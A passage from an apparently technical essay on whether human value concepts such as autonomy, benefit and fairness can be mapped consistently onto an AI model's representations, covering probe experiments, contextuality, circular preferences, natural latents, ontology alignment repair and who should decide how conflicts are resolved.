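The smallest suitable design has three two-valued concepts, read in three pairs, with one pair per context. Lo and colleagues prove that removing any concept, context or value from it makes contextuality impossible. Autonomy, benefit and fairness would work if the same cases make sense in all three contexts. For example, hospital staff might have to decide whether to move a patient who wants to stay, in order to free the bed for a sicker patient and follow a rule about length of stay. The case can be judged as a care decision, an allocation decision or an enforcement decision.

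1. Collect a few thousand such cases and divide them into training cases and test cases.
2. Have a separate group of people label the training cases in each context. Each group judges only its own two concepts and gets no instructions about how they are related.
3. Save the model's activations for every case, using the same text in each context.
4. Fit a separate probe for each context, using only that context's labels.
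5. Run all three probes on all the test cases, which gives two readings of each concept per case.

Leaving out instructions about how the concepts are related avoids the main weakness of the Snow Queen and BERT studies. Fitting the probes separately matters because a single fairness probe trained on labels from both allocation and enforcement would give readings that agree in every context by construction.

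Separately fitted probes will also disagree because of training error. To estimate how much, researchers can fit two probes for the same context on different halves of its labels and count how often they disagree. Only disagreement well above this level is evidence that the contexts differ. Testing a plain fact, such as whether the text mentions a doctor, would also be sensible, because a method that finds context dependence there is probably faulty.

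The people's labels need the same test as the probes. If the human records for the three contexts already have no global section, a probe that copies them well will fail in the same way, and the cause is how people use the concepts. If the human records do fit together but the probes' records do not, the problem is in the model or the probes.

With saved activations, the case-by-case comparison is the main result, and the contextual fraction is mostly a check on the calculation. If researchers can see only a model's text, they would have to ask about each pair in a fresh conversation and rely on how often each answer occurs.

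In that case the sample must be fairly large. Suppose the three statements hold with probability 0.7 on average, so their probabilities add up to 2.1, against a limit of 2. With independent samples, the excess reaches three standard errors at about 570 cases per context. If the same cases appear in every context, the three records are no longer independent, so researchers should estimate the error by resampling whole cases. Signalling would also have to be small, because under Contextuality-by-Default an excess of 0.1 disappears if the frequencies of the three concepts change by 10 percentage points in total. The answer frequencies for the two questions in the Gallup poll changed by more than twice that.

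## Whether human values are exposed to such failures

Until someone runs such a test on value concepts, the evidence has to come from how these concepts work and from theorems about translating between models. It also matters whether a failure arises because people's own concepts don't fit together, because the AI's model lacks something those concepts depend on, or because the maps between them cannot be joined even though both are sound.

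### Three places where an obstruction could lie

If people's judgements of the same cases in different settings had no global section, there would be an obstruction in their own concepts, which could be detected without involving an AI. No fixed map from an AI's states could then reproduce those judgements.

Even if the judgements have a global section, people might judge benefit in the same cases differently in two settings. To check this, researchers can randomly assign judges to the two settings, have both groups judge the same cases, and compare the disagreement between the groups with the disagreement within each group.

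The problem lies in the AI's model if two cases that people judge differently produce the same activations, since no map, however flexible, can then separate them. The AI may also use one internal variable for benefit in care decisions and another in allocation decisions. Researchers can test for this by replacing the activations that carry benefit with those from another case. If the AI's answers about care change but its answers about allocation don't, it probably uses different variables in the two settings.

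That leaves the maps. Suppose the AI's model has a variable x for harm to the patient and a variable y for harm to the staff, each 0 or 1, and people say there is harm if either is 1. Researchers each have two cases and allow only linear maps, of the form ax + by.

| Cases the researcher has | Fitted map |
|---|---|
| Only the patient harmed; only the staff harmed | x + y |
| Only the patient harmed; both harmed | x |
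| Only the staff harmed; both harmed | y |

Each map is exact on its own two cases, and any two maps agree on the case they share. But no linear map fits all three cases, because the coefficients a and b would both have to be 1, which gives 2 instead of 1 when both are harmed. The rule x + y − xy fits all three. If a wider class of maps removes a failure like this, and the new map also works on fresh cases, the failure arose because the original class of maps was too narrow.

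### Concepts that work in patches

People may apply the same word by different rules in different settings. In the philosophy book *Wandering Significance* (2006), Wilson argues that our use of words such as "solidity" and "shape" gradually adapts to different circumstances, and that we often overlook the adjustments.

Hardness is an example of the pattern. Mineralogists compare minerals by checking which one scratches the other. Engineers often press a hard tip into a metal and measure the dent, or they can drop a small weight onto the sample and measure the rebound. The results broadly agree for similar metals. But rubber dents easily and can still give a strong rebound, so it may rate as soft on the dent test and hard on the rebound test.

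This picture of concepts is not a consensus view. Whiting notes, in a review also titled *Wandering Significance*, that the book challenges a deeply entrenched perspective in philosophy. Colour, shape and solidity are physical properties, so extending the idea to values takes a further step.

People might take fairness to mean equal shares when they divide food, reward for effort when they set wages, and priority for the neediest when they assign hospital beds. When everyone works equally hard and has the same needs, all three rules give equal shares, so the local maps agree on those cases.

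Patches like these don't by themselves rule out a global map, because local maps that agree wherever their settings overlap join into a single function. But if a hospital pays a bonus to staff who worked through an epidemic, and the hardest workers are not the neediest, the rules for wages and for need contradict each other. Researchers will probably end up with several local maps for a patchwork concept, and they can join them only if the maps agree where they overlap.

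### Values that lose their definition

It can also become unclear what a value refers to when the model behind it changes. AI safety researchers call this *model splintering*. For example, what people once valued as honour has since split into several more specific ideas, and it is unclear which of them someone who valued honour should now care about.

The formal version starts with an old model, a value function R on its states, and a more detailed new model. Let q be the map that forgets the added detail. A function R* on the new model extends R if

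$$R^*(s) = R(q(s))$$

for every new state s that corresponds to an old one. Many functions usually satisfy this. A value splinters when several reasonable extensions disagree about cases that the old model did not cover.

Suppose an AI learns to respect patients' wishes from cases where what patients say always matches their written instructions. The rules "follow what the patient says" and "follow what the patient wrote" fit those cases equally well, but they conflict when a patient says one thing and wrote another.

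When a value splinters, more than one global map fits the data, and telling the AI which extension people prefer solves the problem. Stating a preference cannot resolve an obstruction, because no global map fits the data.

Splintering can still make the result depend on the order of learning. One AI might at first know only about spoken wishes. It meets every kind of patient, learns to follow what they say, and later finds out about written instructions. A second AI finds out about written instructions when it has met only patients whose instructions match their spoken wishes, and then meets patients for whom the two conflict. Both end up with the same model and the same cases, but the first already has a rule of following spoken wishes, while the second has to choose between them and the written instructions. If it chooses the written instructions, the two orders of learning have produced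 different values, much as a label can change when carried around a loop.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Comparisons between options give the clearest case of values that fit locally but not globally. Suppose someone says how strongly she prefers one option to the other in each pair from A, B and C. She prefers B to A by 3, C to B by 1, and C to A by 1.

A utility function gives each option a number, and the strength of a preference should be the difference between two options' numbers. Any one or two of the comparisons fit some utility function, but all three together do not. If A starts at 0, the first comparison gives B = 3, the second gives C = 4, and the third gives A = 3 instead of 0. This mismatch is the holonomy of the loop, here a shift of the zero point rather than a change of sign.

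*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), by Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye, treats such comparisons as numbers on the edges of a graph and utilities as numbers on its points. It then looks for the utilities whose differences come closest to the comparisons, which here means minimising

$$(u_B - u_A - 3)^2 + (u_C - u_B - 1)^2 + (u_A - u_C + 1)^2$$

Differences between utilities sum to zero around a loop, so the remainder must sum to 3. The sum of its squares is smallest when every edge has a remainder of 1.

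| Comparison | Recorded | Utility part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C over B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A over C | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Total around the loop | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of squares | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The two parts are perpendicular (2 × 1 + 0 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 0), so their squares add up. Utility accounts for 8/11 of the squared size and the circular part for 3/11, or about 27%. In the best utility function, B and C are tied, 2 points above A, even though this person prefers C to B. Jiang and colleagues describe the resulting scores as a generalisation of the Borda count to data with numerical strengths and missing comparisons. The Borda count is a voting method that scores options by their ranks.

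Her preferences don't actually run in a circle. She ranks C above B and B above A, and she also prefers C to A, so only the strengths fail to add up. For three comparisons x, y and z around a loop, the circular share is

$$\frac{(x+y+z)^2}{3\,(x^2+y^2+z^2)}$$

In a true circle x, y and z all have the same sign, so the square of their sum is larger than the sum of their squares, and the share is above 1/3. Without a true circle, the share is at most 2/3. A share of 27% therefore rules out a circle in the order of the options, and any share above 2/3 proves one. For shares between 1/3 and 2/3, the signs of x, y and z determine whether there is a circle.

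Checking options three at a time can miss inconsistencies in longer loops. Suppose a person compares four options, A to D, only with their neighbours in a ring, and each time prefers the next one by 1. No three options have all been compared with each other, so no group of three looks inconsistent, but the total around the ring is 4. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency *harmonic*. If she also compares A with C and prefers C by x, the ring splits into two triangles with totals of 2 − x and 2 + x. At least one of them is inconsistent for any x, and the inconsistency now counts as *locally cyclic*. The kind of inconsistency therefore depends partly on which comparisons people made.

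Almost any real data will have some circular part. If each strength in the first example has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the loop total has a standard deviation of about 0.87, so a total of 3 is hard to explain by chance. Larger sets need more care, because the utility scores can fit a smaller share of the errors. Ten options form 45 pairs, and the scores can fit errors in only 9 of 45 independent directions, so comparisons that were pure noise would be 80% circular on average.

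People often report which option they prefer but not how strongly, and a cycle in the majority's preferences can then be mistaken for contextuality. Suppose a third of people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle although each person's ranking is consistent. This is not contextuality, because the mixture of the three rankings is a global section.

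Any single ranking satisfies at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if a mixture of rankings explains the choices, the frequencies of these three choices add up to at most 2, and in the majority circle they add up to exactly 2. If one person made each of the three choices 90% of the time, the sum would be 2.7. By the calculation for the noisy triangle, consistent rankings could then account for at most 30% of her choices.

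### Concepts that have to translate

There are also reasons to expect that some concepts translate between any two good models of the same world. *Natural Latents*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives conditions under which this is certain. A *latent* is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, for which a person's model and an AI's model predict the same frequencies. Two properties of a latent matter:

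- *Mediation*: once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent with both properties is *natural*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either of two separate portions of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in one portion give us almost no information about those in the other.

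Suppose both models use latents that satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the person's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whichever such latent the AI uses, if and only if the person's latent is natural. The "only if" part has a short proof. The AI could use X₁ itself as its latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. If the guarantee holds, the person's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

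The other direction is just as short when the person's concept V can be worked out exactly from X₁. Let Λ be the AI's latent, and let H(V | Λ) be the uncertainty about V, in bits, that remains once Λ is known. Then

$$H(V \mid \Lambda) = H(V \mid \Lambda, X_2) \le H(V \mid X_2)$$

The equality holds because, given Λ, X₂ adds nothing about X₁ and so nothing about V. The inequality holds because extra information cannot increase the average uncertainty. If X₂ also determines V, the right-hand side is 0 and V is a function of Λ. The argument requires only that the AI's Λ satisfy mediation and that the person's concept V satisfy redundancy, so V doesn't have to explain everything that the two parts have in common.

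The redundancy condition is hard for values to meet. Suppose X₁ is whether one patient gets a bed, X₂ is whether another does, and fairness means that both are treated alike. If each gets a bed half the time, independently, then knowing one patient's outcome leaves the full bit of uncertainty about fairness. Choosing different variables can help. If X₁ and X₂ are instead two complete reports of the same case, each describes both patients, so either may be enough to determine whether the decision was fair. Fairness as a long-run pattern should also meet the condition better than fairness in a single decision. Wentworth and Lorell use a similar example, in which the first 500 rolls of a loaded die and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of its bias.

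X₁ and X₂ can also be two people's verdicts on whether a decision is fair, with V as the first person's verdict. If each says "fair" half the time and they disagree on 1% of cases, the AI's latent leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about V. If they disagree on 10%, the limit is 0.47 bits, nearly half of the initial one bit. The AI may do better than this, but the theorem no longer guarantees much. The guarantee is therefore weakest for values that people disagree about.

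The theorem also applies to one pair of observations at a time. Benefit could be a natural latent in both care decisions and allocation decisions, giving two sound local maps, and the two latents could still differ. They are the same only if each setting contains enough information to work out benefit and both give the same answer in each case. This condition is redundancy between the settings, and the two-state machine fails it.

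Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents do not always exist, and their worked examples are coins, dice, gases and similar systems. They argue that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that explain the observations. This is a reason to expect agreement on temperature, but it supports agreement on fairness only to the extent that fairness leaves similar traces in the world or in what people say.

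### Linear translations between ontologies

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, starts from people's feedback. The aim is to learn what evaluators value even when they misjudge what an AI has done. Each course of events ξ has a list of strengths λ(ξ) for the features people care about, and another list λ̂(ξ) for the features in the AI's model. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ such that

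$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi) \quad \text{for every } \xi$$

By linear algebra, Ψ exists exactly when every weighted combination of cases that sums to zero in the AI's features also sums to zero in the human ones. The example of harm to patients and staff fails this condition. In the AI's variables, (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) is zero, but the same combination of people's judgements is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the AI's model had a third variable for "both harmed", the combination would no longer be zero in the AI's variables, and a linear translation would exist. Larger models are therefore less exposed to this obstruction. Lang and Forré also want a very capable model because a feature such as "this proof is correct" cannot be read from a model that cannot distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones.

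They add a second condition, that Ψ must translate a model of how the evaluator perceives events into the evaluator's actual beliefs. If Ψ meets both conditions, the AI's features can express everything the evaluator might value and the feedback that would follow from it. The converse holds if the evaluator might weight the features in any way.

Lang and Forré assume that an exact translation exists for real AI systems. As support, they cite sparse autoencoders, which map a model's activations linearly to features people can interpret. They call the second condition the most speculative part of their proposal, and one way they suggest to meet it is to prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator.

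A translation also doesn't establish what people value. In one example, evaluators rate pieces of code but never notice a security vulnerability. Their ratings are then consistent with a value function that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding one piece of code in which they do notice the vulnerability removes the ambiguity.

The theory also makes an assumption that matters more here, that the value of a course of events is a weighted sum of its features, with fixed weights. Each course of events then has a single number, so comparisons based on these numbers have no circular part. The theory therefore does not cover someone whose preferences are circular, or someone who gives autonomy more weight in care than in enforcement, unless "autonomy in care" is treated as a separate feature. Lang and Forré point out that, in the extreme, one can always use a single feature called "goodness". However,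 specifying that feature already requires knowing what the person values.

### Whether plain disagreement is the commoner problem

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that obstructions matter much in practice. People can see without sheaf theory that two readings of fairness contradict each other on the same cases, and such contradictions may be far more common than local maps that agree perfectly but still cannot be joined.

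This argument is strong for records of frequencies. The three records in the triangle are compatible only if three pairs of frequencies are exactly equal, and almost any real difference in how people use a concept would make at least one pair unequal. In the Gallup poll, changing the order of two questions was enough to make the frequencies differ.

The argument holds even if contextuality is common among compatible records. Suppose each of three concepts holds half the time, and the probabilities that the three pairs differ are drawn at random between 0 and 1. By the rule for rings, a global section exists in only a third of cases. But real judgements aren't drawn at random, and contextuality without signalling requires the setting to influence the readings while leaving each concept's own frequency unchanged.

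Researchers can produce that cancellation by accident. If they adjust every probe to mark half the test cases as positive, all the frequencies become equal, and the records will look compatible however often the probes contradict each other. If those records then turn out to be contextual, the cause is plain disagreement between the probes, which the adjustment has hidden. With saved activations, comparing the probes' outputs directly would reveal the disagreement, because the contextual fraction can't exceed the share of cases on which the probes disagree.

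The sceptic's argument is weaker for the linear maps of harm, which agree exactly on every case they share, and weakest for preferences. Two comparisons such as "B over A" and "C over B" share only one option, and the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so the two cannot conflict. Any inconsistency first appears when another comparison, such as "A over C", closes the loop.

Developers also often collect human values as preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare answers in pairs, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a single number. Such a model cannot represent the circular part of people's preferences, whatever its size. To measure that part, researchers would need people to compare all three pairs among the same three answers, and to repeat some comparisons to distinguish a circle from noise.

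## What to do when no global map exists

Suppose researchers have ruled out sampling error and faulty probes, and the local maps for care, allocation and enforcement still have no global map. No single reading of autonomy, benefit and fairness fits all three records, so researchers have to give something up. They can drop a context, split a concept in two, accept a single map with errors, or keep the local maps and leave some cases unjudged. The invented triangle, in which exactly one concept of each pair always holds, is simple enough to show what they lose with each choice.

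### Dropping a context

If we drop the enforcement context, the remaining contexts form a chain and have a global map. As the opening example showed, that map always gives autonomy and fairness the same value, so it gets every enforcement decision wrong.

Allowing for noise reduces the conflict only a little. If each pair differs in 90% of decisions instead of all of them, autonomy and fairness can differ only where autonomy matches benefit or benefit matches fairness. That happens in at most 20% of decisions, but autonomy and fairness differ in 90% of decisions in the enforcement record.

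Dropping care or allocation would work just as well and would move the errors to whichever one was dropped. So researchers need a reason other than the frequencies to drop enforcement, such as evidence that the people labelling those cases misunderstood the question. Dropping enforcement is also reasonable if the AI will never handle it, but developers then have to keep the AI out of such cases, because the map will still return an answer for them.

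### Splitting a concept

Researchers can instead split autonomy into two concepts, "autonomy in care" and "autonomy in enforcement". The contexts then form a chain from one version of autonomy through benefit and fairness to the other, so a global map exists again. Each concept takes the opposite value from its neighbour, and the chain has three links, so the two versions of autonomy always take opposite values. If each neighbouring pair differs in only 90% of decisions, the two versions differ in at least 70%, the same figure as the contextual fraction.

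In the earlier example, a patient wants to stay in a bed that a sicker patient needs. If letting the patient stay respects autonomy in the care sense, it must violate autonomy in the enforcement sense, and the two senses also disagree about every other decision. It would be odd to use one word for two ideas that never agree, even though people may well have two ideas of autonomy. Splitting benefit or fairness instead would produce the same opposition between the two senses of that concept, and the frequencies don't show which concept to split.

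A successful split is not evidence of two meanings. Contextuality-by-Default splits every variable by context from the start. In an example from Dzhafarov and Kujala's *Contextuality is About Identity of Random Variables* (2014), Pat watches a monitor that shows pairs of digits, sometimes in red and sometimes in blue. Dzhafarov and Kujala count the red and blue readings as different variables even if their frequencies are identical, and Pat could equally separate the readings by whether her window was open.

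*On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables* (2017) considers the objection that labeling variables by context would make every repetition of an experiment a new variable. It accepts that researchers can count trials as contexts, but then somebody has to choose how to join their readings. Aliakbarzadeh and Kitto (2019), in *Is contextuality about the identity of random variables?*, argue that such labels have limitations as a physical theory. For a value concept, the practical test is to ask the person whose concept it is. Researchers can show her the same cases under both headings and ask whether she accepts that the two versions of autonomy always conflict.

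### The closest single map

As shown earlier, a single map reproduces the pairs' relations at most two thirds of the time on average. Liang and colleagues derive the same limit for Specker's boxes. Tossing a separate coin for each concept already reproduces the relations half the time.

The average also depends on how often each setting comes up. Suppose 60% of decisions concern care, 30% allocation and 10% enforcement. The best map then scores 90% but gets every decision wrong in the rarest setting, enforcement. The map that results from dropping enforcement makes the same errors. Researchers could instead require the map to be equally accurate in all settings, and its accuracy in each would then be two thirds.

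Planning software has a similar problem when no plan satisfies all the constraints. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Constante-Flores and Li, 2023) describes a chatbot that explains the conflict and looks for the smallest total change to the numbers that would allow a solution. It recommends practical changes, such as a larger storage tank rather than a longer day, and waits for the user to confirm them. Fitting one utility function to circular preferences is a similar response. In the triangle, the frequencies of "exactly one holds" must change by a total of at least 1, however the change is divided among the settings, but we have no comparable way to judge how serious an error about autonomy would be.

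### Keeping the local maps

Researchers can also keep all three maps, use each one only in its own setting, and have the AI decline any case that needs all three concepts. Its answers then never contradict the records. If 20% of cases need all three concepts, the AI judges the other 80%.

This works only if the AI never feeds the output of one map into another, because that would bring back the contradiction around the triangle. Developers also need a fixed rule that assigns each case to a setting. The hospital-bed case fits all three settings, so without a rule, someone could pick the setting that gives the verdict they want.

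### Finding the contexts responsible

With many contexts, the conflict may involve only a few of them. Researchers can look for a *smallest inconsistent set*, meaning a set of contexts that has no global map but gains one if any member leaves. Optimisation researchers call the equivalent for constraints an irreducible infeasible subsystem. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes two ways to find one. The additive method starts with nothing and adds constraints while testing for a conflict. The deletion filter works in the opposite direction:

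1. Leave out one context and test whether the rest have a global map.
2. If they do, put the context back. If they don't, leave it out permanently.
3. Do this once for every context.

Chen and colleagues note that a single pass is enough. A context is restored only if the conflict disappears without it, and removing more contexts later cannot make the conflict reappear.

In the triangle, the deletion filter puts all three contexts back, so it finds the conflict but gives no reason to blame one context over another. A larger cover can be more informative. Suppose researchers also read honesty with fairness and honesty with autonomy, and exactly one concept holds in each of these pairs too. There are now two smallest inconsistent sets, each a triangle, and the enforcement context belongs to both. The filter returns only one of them, and which one depends on the order in which it tests the contexts.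 *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which documents a widely available solver, warns that a problem may have many such sets and that the one a program finds need not be the smallest in size.

The full list of these sets determines the possible repairs. Kabir and Meel (2025), in *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes*, describe this relationship for logical formulas. For contexts, it means that a repair must remove at least one context from every smallest inconsistent set. In the honesty example, dropping enforcement is enough. A repair that keeps enforcement must drop one other context from each triangle, which can be done in four ways. Enforcement is therefore the natural context to suspect first, though two other contexts could be at fault instead. Making the full list is often impractical, since thirty contexts can have up to about 155 million smallest inconsistent sets.

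Researchers can run the same search on single entries of the table instead of whole contexts. For the triangle, three entries are enough:

- In care, autonomy sometimes holds without benefit.
- In allocation, benefit and fairness are never both absent.
- In enforcement, autonomy and fairness never hold together.

The allocation record implies that a decision with autonomy but no benefit must have fairness, and the enforcement record rules that out. People can follow this argument without knowing what a global section is, so researchers can ask the labellers which of the three statements they would give up.

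Other sheaf methods find disagreements on the overlaps. *A Sheaf Theoretical Approach to Uncertainty Quantification of Heterogeneous Geolocation Information* (2019) combines four sources of information about the positions of a bear and the researcher tracking it. Its method finds the largest sets of sources that agree within any chosen tolerance. *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces* (2018) measures inconsistency on part of a network, which shows whether the inconsistency is widespread or local. These methods suit maps that plainly disagree, so they would not detect the problem in the triangle.

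### Correspondences between defence ontologies

Ontology engineers already repair maps that look sound one at a time. In their field, an ontology is a published list of classes with logical rules about them. Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, aligned two UK data standards. Defence systems use the Information Exchange Standard (IES) to exchange information about people, events and places, and the Higher Quality Data Model (HQDM) underlies the National Digital Twin. Rovai took 13 close matches from a hand-made list, read them as strict equivalences, and merged the two ontologies. A reasoner, which is a program that derives logical consequences, then applied three tests:

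- *Consistency*: some possible arrangement of things satisfies all the rules.
- *Coherence*: the merger does not force any further class to be empty.
- *Conservativity*: the merger does not imply that one class includes another from the same ontology, unless that ontology already implied it.

The merger was consistent but failed the other two tests. It forced 100 IES classes to be empty, including "witness" and "customer". Rovai traces this to one correspondence, whose target was among 39 HQDM classes that had to be empty even before the alignment. Correspondences from two matching tools also failed.

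| Correspondences | Newly empty classes | New inclusions within one ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made list, read as equivalences | 100 | 218 |
| LogMap | 87 | 103 |
| LogMapLt | 214 | 112 |
| Hand-made list after repair | 0 | 0 |

Both tools matched "event" in IES with "event" in HQDM, even though an IES event lasts for some time and has participants, while an HQDM event is an instant. Two language models made the same mistake in a probe of 12 questions. Tools that match value concepts by name could easily make it too with "fairness".

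A third ontology, Basic Formal Ontology, shows why testing correspondences one at a time is not enough. Equating "entity" in IES with its "material entity" caused no problem by itself, but combined with three other correspondences it emptied 101 classes, because Basic Formal Ontology does not allow anything to be both an object and a process.

Rovai's repair method, *orientation search*, changes the direction of correspondences instead of deleting them. For each pair, it first tries "every X is a Y", and if that fails the tests, it replaces Y with a broader class. It then tries "every Y is an X" and keeps this only if the merger still passes. Eight of the 13 pairs remained equivalent, four became one-way, and one moved to a broader class. The method gives a counterexample for each direction it rejects. For example, "entity" in IES is not equivalent to "individual" in HQDM because HQDM counts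 activities as individuals, while IES keeps events and entities apart. The repairs made by LogMap's own tool also passed the tests, but they made every correspondence one-way.

The tests check only the logic of a correspondence, not whether it is right about the world. The search can also make only certain moves. "Entity" in IES fits safely under "history" in Basic Formal Ontology, but the search missed this because "history" is not a broader class than "material entity", and Rovai had to find it by hand. One person made the list, and only one reasoner produced the results.

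Logical incoherence of this kind is different from contextuality. *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics* (2013) found that most incoherence in a set of biomedical alignments came from rules stating that two classes share no members. One bad correspondence can break such a rule even when there is no loop of records that agree in pairs. Contextual records also need not break any rule. The noisy triangle, for example, allows every combination, so a reasoner has no prohibition to check.

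The noiseless triangle has both problems. If we read its three records as rules for all decisions, they imply that no decision can exist. Weakening "exactly one holds" to "at most one holds" makes the rules coherent, but there is still no global map, because the three frequencies of 1/2 add up to more than 1.

### Who should decide

*Advancing Multi-Context Systems by Inconsistency Management* (Weinzierl, 2011) gives an example in which automatic repair would be dangerous. A hospital connects a patient database, a medical ontology and an expert system. A patient, Sue, has severe pneumonia that only a strong antibiotic can treat, but she is allergic to it, so the system has no valid output. Deleting the rule that passes on her X-ray result would restore consistency, because the system would no longer take into account how ill she is. Weinzierl's methods let designers rank the possible repairs,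 but he argues that a human operator needs help finding the fault.

Developers are well placed to judge whether a probe or a batch of labels is faulty, and so whether to drop a context for that reason, but they have no special authority over what autonomy means. Splitting the concept, dropping a sound record and imposing the closest single map all change its meaning, so the people whose values the AI is supposed to follow should make those decisions. In the hospital, that includes patients as well as the staff who supplied the labels. If they recognise both versions of autonomy as their own, the split describes their concept correctly. Otherwise, they may prefer to revise one of their earlier judgements, which is also a legitimate way to remove the conflict.

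The closest single map is easiest to defend when its errors do little harm and can be reversed, as when the AI only sorts cases for a person to review. The people who would be harmed by the errors should have a say in how those errors are distributed across settings, especially if the map achieves a high average accuracy by fitting one small setting badly.

Keeping the local maps changes the concepts least, so it is a sensible default while people consider the alternatives. But when the AI declines to judge a case, that still affects the outcome. In the hospital-bed case, the first patient stays in the bed and the sicker one waits, so the hospital needs somebody on duty who can decide.
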